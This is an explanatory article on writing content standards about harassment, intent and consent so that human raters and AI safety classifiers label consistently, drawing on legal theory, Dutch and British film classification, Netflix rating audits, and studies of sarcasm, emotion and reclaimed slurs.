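# Writing content standards on intent and consent that human raters and AI classifiers apply consistently

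## What an interpretive content standard is

A content standard is a written rule for deciding which texts, images or films belong in a category such as harassment, hate speech or adult material. Some standards need little judgement. A ban on posting credit card numbers, for example, only requires checking whether a card number is there. Others contain interpretive terms, such as "intended", "consensual" or "harassment". Applying these terms requires a judgement about meaning, purpose or agreement that the surface of the content does not settle.

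Film classification examiners apply standards of this kind when they give a film an age rating. Social media platforms employ moderators to apply them to posts, and platforms and AI developers now use AI models for the same job. A person who applies a standard is a rater, and an AI model that does so is a classifier. A label is the decision, such as "violates" or "does not violate", that either one records for an item.

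Take an invented rule: "No harassment of a real person." Few people would object to it. Now apply it to three cases.

- A manager writes to a named employee: "Your last three reports were careless, your colleagues no longer trust your figures, and I would not hire you again."
- A newspaper reports that a town councillor has resigned, and prints a message she received: "We know which school your children go to."
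- A user shows an AI assistant a furious message to a former business partner, who the user believes cheated them, and writes: "Make this hit harder."

Careful readers disagree about all three examples. In the work review, one reader sees a humiliating attack on a named person and another sees unkind but ordinary management. With the news report, everyone agrees that the original message was harassment, but they disagree about whether printing it is too. The angry message is harder still because nobody has sent it yet, so a reader has to guess what the user will do with the text and decide whether the rule covers helping someone to write.

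Companies face the same questions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco's definition of harassment began as three documents: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook where the labelling team kept its rulings on matters like workplace criticism, and a prompt in computer code. The three contradicted one another, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment.

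### From the written rule to the safeguard

The usual route from a policy to an automated system has several steps, which Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, set out. Policy experts write guidelines. Raters use the guidelines to label examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labelled examples. Somewhere along the way the team settles on a reference label for each item, meaning the label it will treat as correct when it scores raters and classifiers. The finished classifier then serves as a safeguard, which limits harmful requests to an AI model or harmful answers from it. (Developers can also train the limits into the model itself.)

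Suppose whoever wrote the harassment rule assumed that news reporting was exempt but never wrote that down. Two of three raters see a threat against a real person in the newspaper report and choose "violates", so the team records that as the reference label. The same happens with a few hundred similar articles, and the classifier learns to treat threatening words about a real person as a violation. Months later, the councillor pastes the message into an AI assistant to ask whether she should go to the police, and the safeguard blocks her. The accuracy test doesn't reveal the mistake because its reference labels come from the same raters, so blocking her counts as correct.

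Berlin and Swanda list several users of these labels: safeguards that block content in real time, teams that produce training data, evaluators who measure a model's safety, and writers who explain to customers what the system detects. Most published categories have a definition of one or two sentences, and these users fill the gaps from habit. Raters rely on what colleagues have told them, AI models on their training data, and documentation writers on the category's name.

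In a newer approach, the company uses no labelled examples and gives the policy text directly to a large language model, which reads it afresh for each item. Palla and colleagues say this is faster, because a change of wording takes effect at once, whereas teams seldom relabel old data. But it loses the benefit of a large labelled dataset, which smooths out scattered mistakes. When a decision is wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the policy's wording or the model's reading of it is at fault.

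A list of principles is also not a complete procedure for deciding, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows. If the harassment rule sits beside a second rule, "allow news reporting", raters need to know which takes precedence when the two conflict. Clifford and colleagues took records of people choosing the better of two AI answers, along with short lists of principles that might explain the choices. They applied each list in two ways: a language model read the whole list and picked an answer, or each principle got one vote. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, when coin-flipping would give about 50%. Those principles concerned the quality of answers, so the figure won't carry over to harassment, but the problem of not specifying which principle takes precedence will.

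The problem also affects models that learn their behaviour from written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on the results. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's list and had five AI models judge whether real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This probably overstates the disagreement in practice, because many of the original rules were guidance for choosing between two answers, and the researchers rewrote them as standalone commands. Still, developers train models on such judgements, so any confusion about a rule's wording directly affects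 what the model learns.

### Settling cases in advance, or one at a time

Lawyers use the word "standard" in a narrower sense. Lawmakers fix the content of a legal rule before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. For a legal standard, they set a general requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and a court decides afterwards what that requirement meant. A content standard can take either form. "No harassment of a real person" is a standard in the lawyer's sense, while "no message that contains both a threat of violence and the name of a living person" is a rule.

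According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. A rule is drafted once, but a standard has to be interpreted for every decision, so the choice between them depends heavily on volume. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detailed harassment rule takes 400 hours longer to write than a vague one and saves raters two minutes an item. The time saved would match the extra drafting time after 12,000 items. A body that rated five films a day would need more than six years to rate that many, while a large platform would need very little time. Facebook moved to more detailed rules in 2009, when Dave Willner, who had joined the moderation team, drafted roughly 15,000 words to replace the moderators' list of things to delete, which was about one page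 long.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a requirement when they can easily find out what it is. The manager writing the harsh review can check it against a rule before sending it, but under a standard the manager learns only afterwards whether it complies.

Kaplow distinguishes how early drafters settle a question from how much detail they write. Too much detail may bring back the guesswork that a rule is meant to remove. Berlin and Swanda's harassment document, for example, runs to more than 300 lines, and they argue that human raters cannot keep that much in mind while working and so fall back on intuition.

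The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, that no rule, however long, can settle every case in advance. In his example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". Language is part of the cause, but he adds two deeper causes. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result they have not fully decided what they want. They chose quiet over cars, but never considered whether to give up a little quiet for the sake of children with toys. When the toy car turns up, someone has to make that choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

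Drafters can avoid the choice by freezing the meaning of a word, but they then settle future cases "in the dark", in Hart's phrase, and include things they would have wanted to leave out. The frozen harassment rule above, which requires a threat of violence and a name, catches a newspaper that quotes an explicit death threat against a named politician. It also misses "We know which school your children go to", even when the sender posts it through the councillor's door, because those words neither mention violence nor name anyone.

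Hart had used the park example earlier, in a 1957 lecture, where he argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller disagreed. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the rule would apply to a working army truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was about memorials. Fuller also imagined two men charged under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other brought a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Although only the first man slept, Fuller would not expect a sensible judge to fine him and release the other. According to Schauer (2008), in *A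 Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller claimed that a rule's language alone could never determine any legal outcome.

That may go too far. But the quoted threat in the newspaper is similar to the truck, since the words fit the category but the purpose doesn't. A drafter can take something from each side by writing down both the plain cases and what the rule is for.

Law leaves many questions open on purpose. Hart notes that where one fact nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing, lawmakers can write a firm rule with a few exceptions. Where circumstances vary too much, they require "reasonable care" and let courts work out what that means case by case. By that reasoning, an explicit death threat sent to its target suits a firm rule, and the work review suits a looser test plus a growing file of past decisions. But the looser test needs something like a court, and He and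 colleagues observe that AI training has no equivalent of an appeal court or of a public record of what the drafters intended. Unless a company builds a substitute, each rater's reading of "harassment" is final.

Ambiguity can still be useful in letting a policy adapt to new technology, as Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) note in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They define ambiguity as disagreement among a group of raters about how a policy applies to a set of cases, so the same sentence can be clear for one set of cases and ambiguous for another. They found no sign of support for the common belief that ambiguity helps opponents compromise. In the two large public discussions they studied, vaguer statements did not attract broader support. Participants were only expressing opinions, so this is weak evidence about enforced rules, but it does count against leaving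 "harassment" vague to help a drafting committee agree.

### Agreement and correctness

Labels can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater at different times, give the same item the same label. Validity is how well the labels capture what the standard's writers meant to capture.

Suppose three raters review ten items, each containing a threat against a real person. In four of them, the sender is addressing the target. The other six are news articles that quote a threat, and the standard is meant to allow news. The raters treat any threat as a violation, so they agree on all ten items and are wrong on six. A second team of three tries to work out the purpose of each item. Its raters all label eight items correctly, and on the remaining two articles one rater dissents from a correct majority. A supervisor who looked only at agreement would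 keep the first team because it is more reliable, even though the second team's majority labels are all correct.

Disagreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. If an item has one correct label out of two, a pair of raters who differ cannot both be right. So if they differ on 20% of items, their average accuracy can be at most 90%. Poor reliability therefore limits validity, but raters can agree on every item and still be wrong.

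Raters sometimes agree because they make the same mistake. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of their human raters disagreed with most of the AI models reading the same document. In some of these cases, the human majority had reacted to alarming words without working through the document's tests. They flagged death threats with no identifiable target, or political criticism of public figures. Berlin and Swanda also warn that AI models from one family have similar biases, so their agreement is poor evidence that a definition is clear.

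### One enforced view, or many recorded ones

Whether disagreement counts as a mistake depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates two aims. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own view, and researchers keep the differences between them as information. For the work review, the prescriptive question is "Does this meet our definition of harassment?" and the descriptive one is "Do you personally feel that this is harassment?"

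Asking raters to apply a definition instead of their own opinion is not enough to make them agree. In a hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters with only a short definition agreed about as little as raters giving their personal opinion, while raters with detailed guidelines agreed much more.

A safeguard usually needs prescriptive labels because it has to do one thing with each message. If two managers send the same review, the company will want the same result for both, based on its policy rather than on whichever raters were on shift. When raters disagree under prescriptive labelling, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and someone can find out which and fix it. Outsiders can also argue with the view the guidelines express, because it is written down. Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is not to choose between descriptive and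 prescriptive labelling, which they say has been the norm in language research. The resulting data neither captures a range of opinion properly nor applies one policy.

The drawback is that somebody has to pick the view, and may do so without hearing from the people it affects most. Descriptive labelling can help at that stage. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite found that people in eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful. With a survey like that, a drafter knows where people will disagree before writing the standard. Other researchers train models to predict how a chosen group would judge each item, but someone at the company still has to choose the group and decide how many of its members must object before the safeguard blocks a message.

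## How film classification bodies get consistent ratings

Film classification bodies applied prescriptive standards long before platforms or AI developers needed to. Each has to give a film one age rating under one set of criteria, regardless of which rater watches it. At the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which has rated films since 1912, trained officers assess a film's context, tone and apparent intention against published guidelines, then choose an age rating.

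In the Dutch system, Kijkwijzer, coders answer questions about what a film contains, such as whether anyone suffers a serious injury, and a computer program calculates the age rating from their answers. A team with a harassment standard could ask raters directly whether a message is harassment, or it could ask whether the message contains a threat and whether the sender is addressing the target, then use a formula to produce the label.

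### How Kijkwijzer rates a slapstick burglary

The Dutch film and television industry set up an institute, NICAM, in 1999 to run the system. Companies' own coders rate their productions, while NICAM trains the coders and checks samples of their work. Coders may be tempted to choose too low a rating, since a lower rating allows a larger audience, and factual questions make that choice harder to rationalize.

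The media researcher Patti Valkenburg and her colleagues designed the questionnaire and described it in 2002. Their rating key for violence depends on whether the violence is feasible, impressive or slapstick, and whether it leads to serious injury. *Home Alone*, the 1990 comedy in which a boy defends his house against two burglars with painful traps, can serve as an example. The definitions that follow come from version 4.1 of NICAM's form, a later edition whose examples include a film from 2004.

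The coder first checks whether there is any physical violence. NICAM defines this as violence that a living being uses consciously and voluntarily against another, and includes violence by good characters against criminals. So the boy's traps count, even though he is defending his home.

Under NICAM's definition, violence is feasible if somebody could in principle carry it out. Fist fights, gun fights and tank attacks are feasible, but the laser battles in *Star Wars* are not. Swinging a paint tin at a burglar's head is also feasible, so the coder answers "once or more".

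Impressive violence is harder to identify. It gives viewers the impression that the violence is serious and that the attacker means it to be. Coders can't observe an attacker's intention, so the form supplies indicators, which are observable facts that a standard accepts as evidence of something like intent. Coders look for harsh violence, a visibly hurt victim or a close-up of the consequences. The form also lists devices film-makers use to create the effect, such as slow motion and exciting music. The boxing in *Rocky* counts as impressive, but the sword fighting in *Hook* does not. The burglars in *Home Alone* often howl, but the film plays it for laughs, so a coder would probably answer "never". Two coders seem most likely to differ on this answer.

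The question about serious injury is easier to answer, because NICAM tells coders to judge the injury and ignore how dangerous the act was. Severed limbs and gushing blood count as serious, but a broken nose or a black eye does not. The burglar who is hit in the face with a paint tin gets up again, so the coder answers "never", even though the blow could kill a real person. Lastly, the coder decides whether all the violence takes place in a slapstick context. The answer is yes, because the form lists *Home Alone* as an example, along with Laurel and Hardy.

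The program then combines the answers into a rating. In a simplified key with invented age limits, feasible violence gives a rating of 6, feasible and impressive violence gives 12, and a serious injury on top of both gives 16. The rating drops one step if all the violence is slapstick. *Home Alone* would score 6 and drop to "all ages". Adding one realistic stabbing would raise the rating to 16, because the film would then contain feasible, impressive violence with a serious injury, and not all of its violence would be slapstick. Coders who give the same answers always get the same rating, so any inconsistency must come from the answers.

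### Questions that did not work

Much therefore depends on which questions the form includes. Valkenburg and her colleagues dropped psychological violence because coders could not rate it reliably. They also dropped questions about whether violence was justified or rewarded and whether the perpetrator was attractive, because nearly all fiction contains such violence and the answers would hardly have distinguished one film from another. Most action films, for example, have an attractive hero who fights for a good reason and wins.

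Anyone drafting a content standard can look for both faults by giving a few dozen items to several raters. A question that splits the raters needs to be rewritten or removed. If they all answer "yes" to nearly every item, agreement will look excellent, but the question adds almost nothing to the final label.

However, removing a question can leave some abuse unrecorded. A film about a man who terrorises his wife for years without hitting her would get no "yes" answers to the questions on physical violence. Version 4.1 captures some of this abuse through its questions on fear, where coders record whether anyone shows physical signs of extreme fright, such as trembling or loss of speech, and whether anyone makes a visible threat with a weapon, but quiet humiliation often involves neither.

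NICAM treats a film's attitude in a similar way. Two viewers can easily disagree about whether a film shows racism in order to attack it. So coders record whether the film explicitly condemns discrimination, as *12 Angry Men* does, or whether all the discrimination comes from a comic anti-hero like Basil Fawlty. Coders can probably agree on those facts more easily than on the film's purpose. But a serious drama that leaves viewers to work out that the bigot is wrong meets neither condition.

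Valkenburg and her colleagues also found that coders needed very explicit examples to answer reliably. Version 4.1 names films or programmes beside most of its questions, often including both examples that meet the criterion and examples that don't. These references go out of date. A coder who has never seen *Hook* learns little from a mention of its sword fights, and a new coder today may know few of the talk shows listed.

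### How often the coders were right

NICAM's spot checks for 2005 found that 83% of television programmes and 93% of cinema films were rated correctly, according to *Metatoezicht NICAM* (2006), a letter to the government from the Dutch media regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media. The regulator considers 90% or more good and anything below 80% insufficient.

NICAM also sent every coder a DVD with three clips of 10 to 15 minutes each. On the first clip, 97% of coders reached the reference rating, but only 68% did on the second and 69% on the third. NICAM reported that coders had trouble with the word "often". The test was partly at fault, because in version 4.1 "often" means that something takes up a fairly large part of the whole film, which coders cannot judge from a short clip. NICAM decided that from the following year it would test coders on complete productions. Most questions in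 version 4.1 offer a choice between "never" and "once or more", and "often" remains mainly in questions about sexual acts.

The regulator and NICAM agreed that the clips did not show how many real productions had the wrong rating. They still found the test useful, because it showed which coders needed retraining and which questions caused trouble.

Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluatie NICAM*, give later results.

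| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders who matched the reference in the yearly test | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Cinema ratings correct | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Television ratings correct | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Video-on-demand ratings correct | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

In the test row, a rise from 63% to 85% may only mean that NICAM picked an easier title, because each year about 300 coders all rate the same film or television episode. In 2016, more than a third of coders did not match the reference on the test title, yet every cinema rating that NICAM checked that year was correct. Ordinary releases probably include many films that are easy to rate.

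Small samples may explain why the video-on-demand figures vary so much, though Mulder and colleagues give no sample sizes for those years. In 2019, NICAM and the regulator agreed on a random sample of 180 titles every two years. If 90% of those were rated correctly, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. It would be nearly eight points for each medium if NICAM divided the sample equally between cinema, television and video on demand.

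None of these percentages is corrected for chance. If, hypothetically, 70% of television programmes deserved "all ages", a coder who gave every programme that rating without watching any would be right 70% of the time, and a score of 83% would be only 13 points higher.

The reference rating in these checks is also NICAM's own, so the checks measure how well coders reproduce NICAM's reading of the form and would not show if the form measured the wrong things. To find that out, the Dutch bodies rely on other evidence, most of it weak. Complaints led to changes in 29 of 8,092 ratings (0.36%) in 2018, while NICAM's checks that year found 14% of television ratings wrong. Most viewers evidently don't notice wrong ratings or don't report them. Parents' trust is no better a guide, since surveys found that 94% of parents considered the age advice reliable, but in 2017 only 71% of the video-on-demand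 ratings NICAM checked were correct.

Comparison with other countries comes closer to an independent test. For 2005, NICAM compared its ratings of 36 films with those in five other countries, after converting the foreign categories to its own, and 90.2% matched. It left out France, which tends to give lower ratings. Later comparisons covered 48 films a year. When a Dutch rating differed from the foreign ones, NICAM looked at the film again, but it never changed a rating as a result. That may be reasonable, since other countries also consider context and suitability while Kijkwijzer considers only possible harm, but it makes the comparison a weak check.

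A committee of academics keeps the questionnaire up to date. It made eleven recommendations about the criteria between 2015 and 2018, and the changes it prompted in 2018 took account of injuries to animals and how series for teenagers portray suicide. The committee also declared the questionnaire valid at the end of 2019, so it was assessing a form that it maintains itself.

### Public consultation and whole-film judgement

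The BBFC starts from public opinion, and updates its guidelines every four to five years to keep up with what people in the UK expect (BBFC, 2026). The most recent consultation, in 2023, involved 12,000 people. According to Internet Matters' *How BBFC age ratings can help you navigate streaming services*, people wanted slightly more caution about sex at the border between 12 and 15, and had become more tolerant of comic sex references between 15 and 18.

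The BBFC combines the two kinds of labelling that Röttger and colleagues separate. It collects differing opinions first, then settles on one view and has its officers enforce it. The consultation is good evidence that the guidelines reflect what the public wants, but it can't show whether two officers would apply them in the same way. The BBFC publicises that 90% of parents trust its ratings all or most of the time, but the Dutch figures suggest that such trust can coexist with a fair number of errors.

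Officers can consider details that a questionnaire doesn't cover. *Harnessing 110 years of insights*, a 2023 talk the BBFC gave jointly with Amazon, gives the example of a film that gets a higher rating if its main character becomes a victim of violence at home rather than in someone else's house. Kijkwijzer's form has a question on whether frightening scenes take place in a realistic setting, but any ordinary house counts as realistic, so the answer would be the same in both cases. NICAM could add a question about whose house it is, but the form would keep growing if it did this for every such detail.

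People judging a whole film can also reasonably disagree. Members of Australia's Classification Board similarly apply a code and guidelines. According to Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018), they sometimes split over "borderline" decisions, where there can be equally valid arguments for the higher and the lower rating. Because only one rating is published, anyone who later uses these ratings to score a classifier will count the other defensible answer as an error.

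### AI that flags scenes for officers

In 2025 the BBFC used its own AI tool for the first time, to help rate the whole HBO Max catalogue before the service launched in the UK in March 2026. The tool flags material such as violence, nudity or strong language, and officers review what it flags. Only people decide the rating and the content advice.

The BBFC finished the catalogue in six months and estimates that officers would otherwise have needed 1,570 working days. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures calendar time and the second measures labour. Thirteen officers working normally for six months would also put in roughly 1,600 days. Nobody outside the BBFC can calculate how much time the tool saved without knowing how many officers worked on the catalogue.

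The error rate is even harder to establish, because neither press coverage nor the BBFC's own announcement gives one. *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (Roseveare, 2026) reports only that the BBFC tested the tool against its main content issues beforehand. Results from an early prototype suggest where mistakes are likely. The developers trained it on clips of about 30 seconds cut from more than 1,600 full or partial films, and in 2023 the BBFC reported that it was 80% accurate at identifying content issues. It did well on extreme violence and on clips with nothing to report, but struggled to distinguish moderate violence from strong. It classified one clip of a stick poking into some goo as a very violent stabbing.

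Clip length explains part of this. A model given only half a minute of film cannot determine whose house the characters are in, just as the Dutch coders could not tell from twelve minutes whether something happened often. The HBO Max tool may well be much better. The BBFC (2025) has also received nearly £1 million from the government to develop Mira, a scanning tool that records how strong each issue is and when it occurs.

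An overall accuracy figure would not be enough. Officers can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but if they use the flags to decide where to look, they may never see a scene the tool missed. The figure needed is the share of real issues the tool finds, broken down by type and strength.

### When companies rate their own films

Regulators are also moving towards tools that produce the rating itself, because there is so much content to rate. The BBFC rated a record 1,315 cinema films in 2025, whereas Netflix's tool made 2,027 decisions for Australia alone in 2018. *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content* (Roseveare, 2020) describes how, in the UK, Netflix staff watched the catalogue and tagged sex, violence and bad language, and an algorithm then produced the age ratings. Kijkwijzer divides the work similarly. The BBFC sets the standards and audits the ratings. It has had the same arrangement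 with Prime Video since 2025, but its announcements about these partnerships contain no audit results.

Australia has published two audits of its version of the Netflix tool, which are unusually informative because the Classification Board rated the same titles. During the pilot, the government spent almost a year checking 119 titles while Netflix adjusted the tool. It then evaluated the tool on a new random sample, so that Netflix could not score well just by fixing the titles officials had already complained about. Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) covers a second random sample, from the following year.

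| | Pilot (decisions from late 2017) | Monitoring (decisions from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in the random sample | 127 | 66 |
| Same rating as the Board | 92% | 74% |
| One level higher than the Board | 4% | 20% |
| One level lower than the Board | 4% | 6% |
| Official headline: same or one level higher | 96% | 94% |

The headline figure hardly changed, while exact matches fell by 18 points. The government had agreed with Netflix that a rating one level too high would count as consistent if the case was borderline, on the grounds that a rating that is too low fails to protect viewers. In practice, the headline figures for both samples treat every rating one level too high as borderline. These include a case few people would consider borderline, a David Attenborough nature series that the tool rated PG for "Predatory Animal Behaviour" and the Board rated G, for general viewing.

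Treating a rating that is too low as the worse mistake is reasonable, but a measure that doesn't count ratings that are too high can't show when a tool is becoming stricter. For example, a safeguard that blocked every message mentioning a threat would score very well on such a measure.

The government suggested that the smaller sample might explain why a broader score, which also took account of the content advice, fell from 93% to 89%. That is plausible for such a small change, but it doesn't explain the drop in exact matches. If the true rate had stayed the same, samples of these sizes would differ by that much only about once in a thousand times. The tool or the catalogue may have changed, but the audit also changed. In the pilot, trained assessors watched the films and wrote reports, and the Board could choose whether to watch as well. In the second audit, the Board watched every title.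 Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from a more demanding check.

The Board also revoked 53 of the 66 decisions in the second sample, but in 36 of those the rating was right and the Board only wanted different content advice. A similar difference arose over the series *Chilling Adventures of Sabrina*, one of a separate group of titles that officials picked out for checking. The tool listed strong blood and gore as a separate item, while the Board preferred "Strong horror themes and violence". The tool picks phrases from a fixed list, whereas the Board words its advice freely.

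Revocation counts are therefore a poor measure of error. Australia's Classification Board publishes them for four tools in its 2024–25 annual report. One of these, from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), rates mobile and online games. A game's developer fills in a questionnaire, and the IARC software produces a separate rating for each participating country. Australian Classification says ongoing checks have shown that these ratings match community standards, but it gives no numbers. Numbers would be especially useful for this tool because the developer answering the questions wants to sell the game.

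### What each design gains and loses

A fixed key makes disagreements easier to resolve. When a third of Dutch coders did not match the reference on a clip, NICAM could compare their answers question by question and see where they differed. Two officers who disagree about a film's tone may not have anything that specific to correct.

Separate answers can also be reused. The IARC software produces several countries' ratings from one questionnaire, and in 2025 the BBFC began testing CLEARD, a tool that does something similar with the notes from one expert viewing (BBFC, 2025). A company that stored such answers for its harassment labels could change the formula and recalculate every old label without anyone rereading the messages, as long as the raters had recorded every fact the new policy needs.

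If the questions omit something relevant, the program gives an invalid rating to every film whose rating depends on it, even if the coders agree perfectly. BBFC officers can respond to a film that nobody foresaw, and Hart thought no rule could avoid such cases. But officers may respond differently from one another, and without published agreement figures for them, it is impossible to say how much reliability the BBFC loses through this flexibility.

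The Australian audits come closest to a direct comparison, because a tool and the Board rated the same titles. The tool, which follows a fixed procedure, usually reached the Board's rating. In the second sample, it was stricter than the Board on 13 of the 17 titles where they differed. The audits can't show which was right about those 17 titles, because they treat the Board's rating as correct.

For a harassment standard, the best choice probably differs from case to case. The Dutch approach suits the newspaper report that quotes a threat to a councillor. Raters could answer a question about whether the writer is reporting someone else's words, and a key that used the answer would have kept the safeguard from blocking her. The manager's brutal work review is more like the attack in the character's own home. Judging it depends largely on how the whole review reads and on the two people's history,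 and a list of questions that covered all that might be too long for raters to use.

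## Writing rules that depend on intent

A rule against messages "intended to intimidate" usually makes raters guess what the writer intended. They can read "We know which school your children go to", but they can't see what the writer was thinking. By contrast, a Dutch coder deciding whether an attacker in a film means a punch seriously has all the evidence there is, because a fictional attacker has no thoughts beyond what the film shows.

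### Three meanings of "intent"

"Intent" can refer to what the author had in mind. Only the author knows this, and an author who faces a ban has a reason to lie. The person who wrote to the councillor could say the message was a clumsy joke, and nothing in its eight words would disprove that.

Intent can also mean what a reasonable reader would infer, which raters can judge from the message and its setting. For example, an anonymous stranger has no obvious friendly reason to tell a politician that he knows where her children go to school. Under this definition, the sender's later denial makes no difference.

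With AI models, "intent" often means what the user wants from the model. Raters can tell from a request like "Make this hit harder" that the user wants a harsher message, but not whether the user will send it.

A drafter also has to say whose intent counts. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) points out that the person who creates content and the person who shares it may have different aims. In the news report, the sender's aim was to frighten the councillor, while the newspaper's was to inform its readers.

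The platform policies that Wang and colleagues quote treat intent differently. Twitter counted a group as a "hateful entity" only if it had intentionally promoted hateful conduct. Instagram treated intent as an excuse, and might allow hate speech that a user shared to challenge it, if the user made that purpose clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does" attack people over attributes such as race, so an attack counted whether or not the author meant it.

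### How often outsiders misread authors

Researchers need an author's own answer to find out how well outsiders judge what the author meant. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users also had to explain the sarcastic tweet and rewrite it without the sarcasm, which made careless answers less likely. Three outsiders then labelled each tweet in a test set of 459, and the majority decided the outsiders' label.

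| | Outsiders said sarcastic | Outsiders said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The outsiders missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not. They labeled 83% of the tweets correctly, but calling every tweet sincere would have been correct for 81%. They also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

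Oprea and Magdy found a similar gap in an older dataset. It included 831 tweets that their writers had tagged with #sarcasm or a similar hashtag. Outsiders who read the tweets without the tags labelled 58% as not sarcastic. Some of the writers may only have been talking about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" Others may have added the tag because they knew the words alone would mislead people.

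More recently, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders identify the emotions expressed in social media posts. The study collected 729 posts from 123 writers, who picked the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27 or chose "neutral". It scored outsiders with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the writers' emotions a rater found with the share of the rater's choices that were right. Raters of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and raters who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Five AI models scored 0.40 as a group.

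The models' lead is less impressive than it looks. Only 38% of the emotions they chose were right, the same as for the better group of humans, and they scored higher because they found more of the authors' emotions. They also tended to agree with one another more than the humans did, while still being wrong about the authors much of the time. (The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.)

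These figures probably overstate how often raters would misread a plain threat, because sarcastic authors say one thing and mean another, and choosing among 28 labels is hard. But a harassment standard needs the word "intent" mainly for messages whose meaning is unclear.

Oprea and Magdy's *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that an author's earlier tweets helped predict whether the author meant sarcasm, but not whether outsiders would see it. A team should therefore show raters the author's history if it wants to know what the author meant, but it may not need to if it only wants to know how a message comes across.

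### What raters get to see

Few of the datasets used to train abuse classifiers give raters that kind of help. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 English-language datasets published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 20 mentioned intent in their instructions, 15 gave raters some context, such as the surrounding conversation or the author's profile, and 14 asked raters to identify the target. Only three did all of these. By their listing, 12 of the 20 that mentioned intent gave raters no context.

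A classifier trained on such labels learns which words make raters suspect bad intent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the classifier ToxicBert flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Classifiers seldom receive more evidence than the raters did. Of 168 papers on detecting abuse, only 16 used information about the user, the most common kind of extra evidence.

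Adding context can make raters agree less often, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Two raters who see only the angry message to the former business partner might both call it a violation. If they also read ten earlier emails about the missing money, one may sympathise with the sender while the other sees an escalating campaign. Even so, their labels may be more accurate on average.

### The same slur, used with pride or contempt

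Some communities have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, so the same word can express affection or contempt depending on who says it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well AI models tell the difference. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority label, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", served as the reference.

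Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's LlamaGuard 3. They also tested Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity. The systems agreed poorly with the community's labels, with kappas between -0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a more detailed prompt. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

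The detailed prompt defined both labels and told the model to assume the author belonged to the community. F1 scores rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models also repeated the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever label they assigned.

ShieldGemma, a moderation system that reads a written policy, was given one extra statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely because it became more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang could not correct LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard this way because those models' answers don't vary with the prompt.

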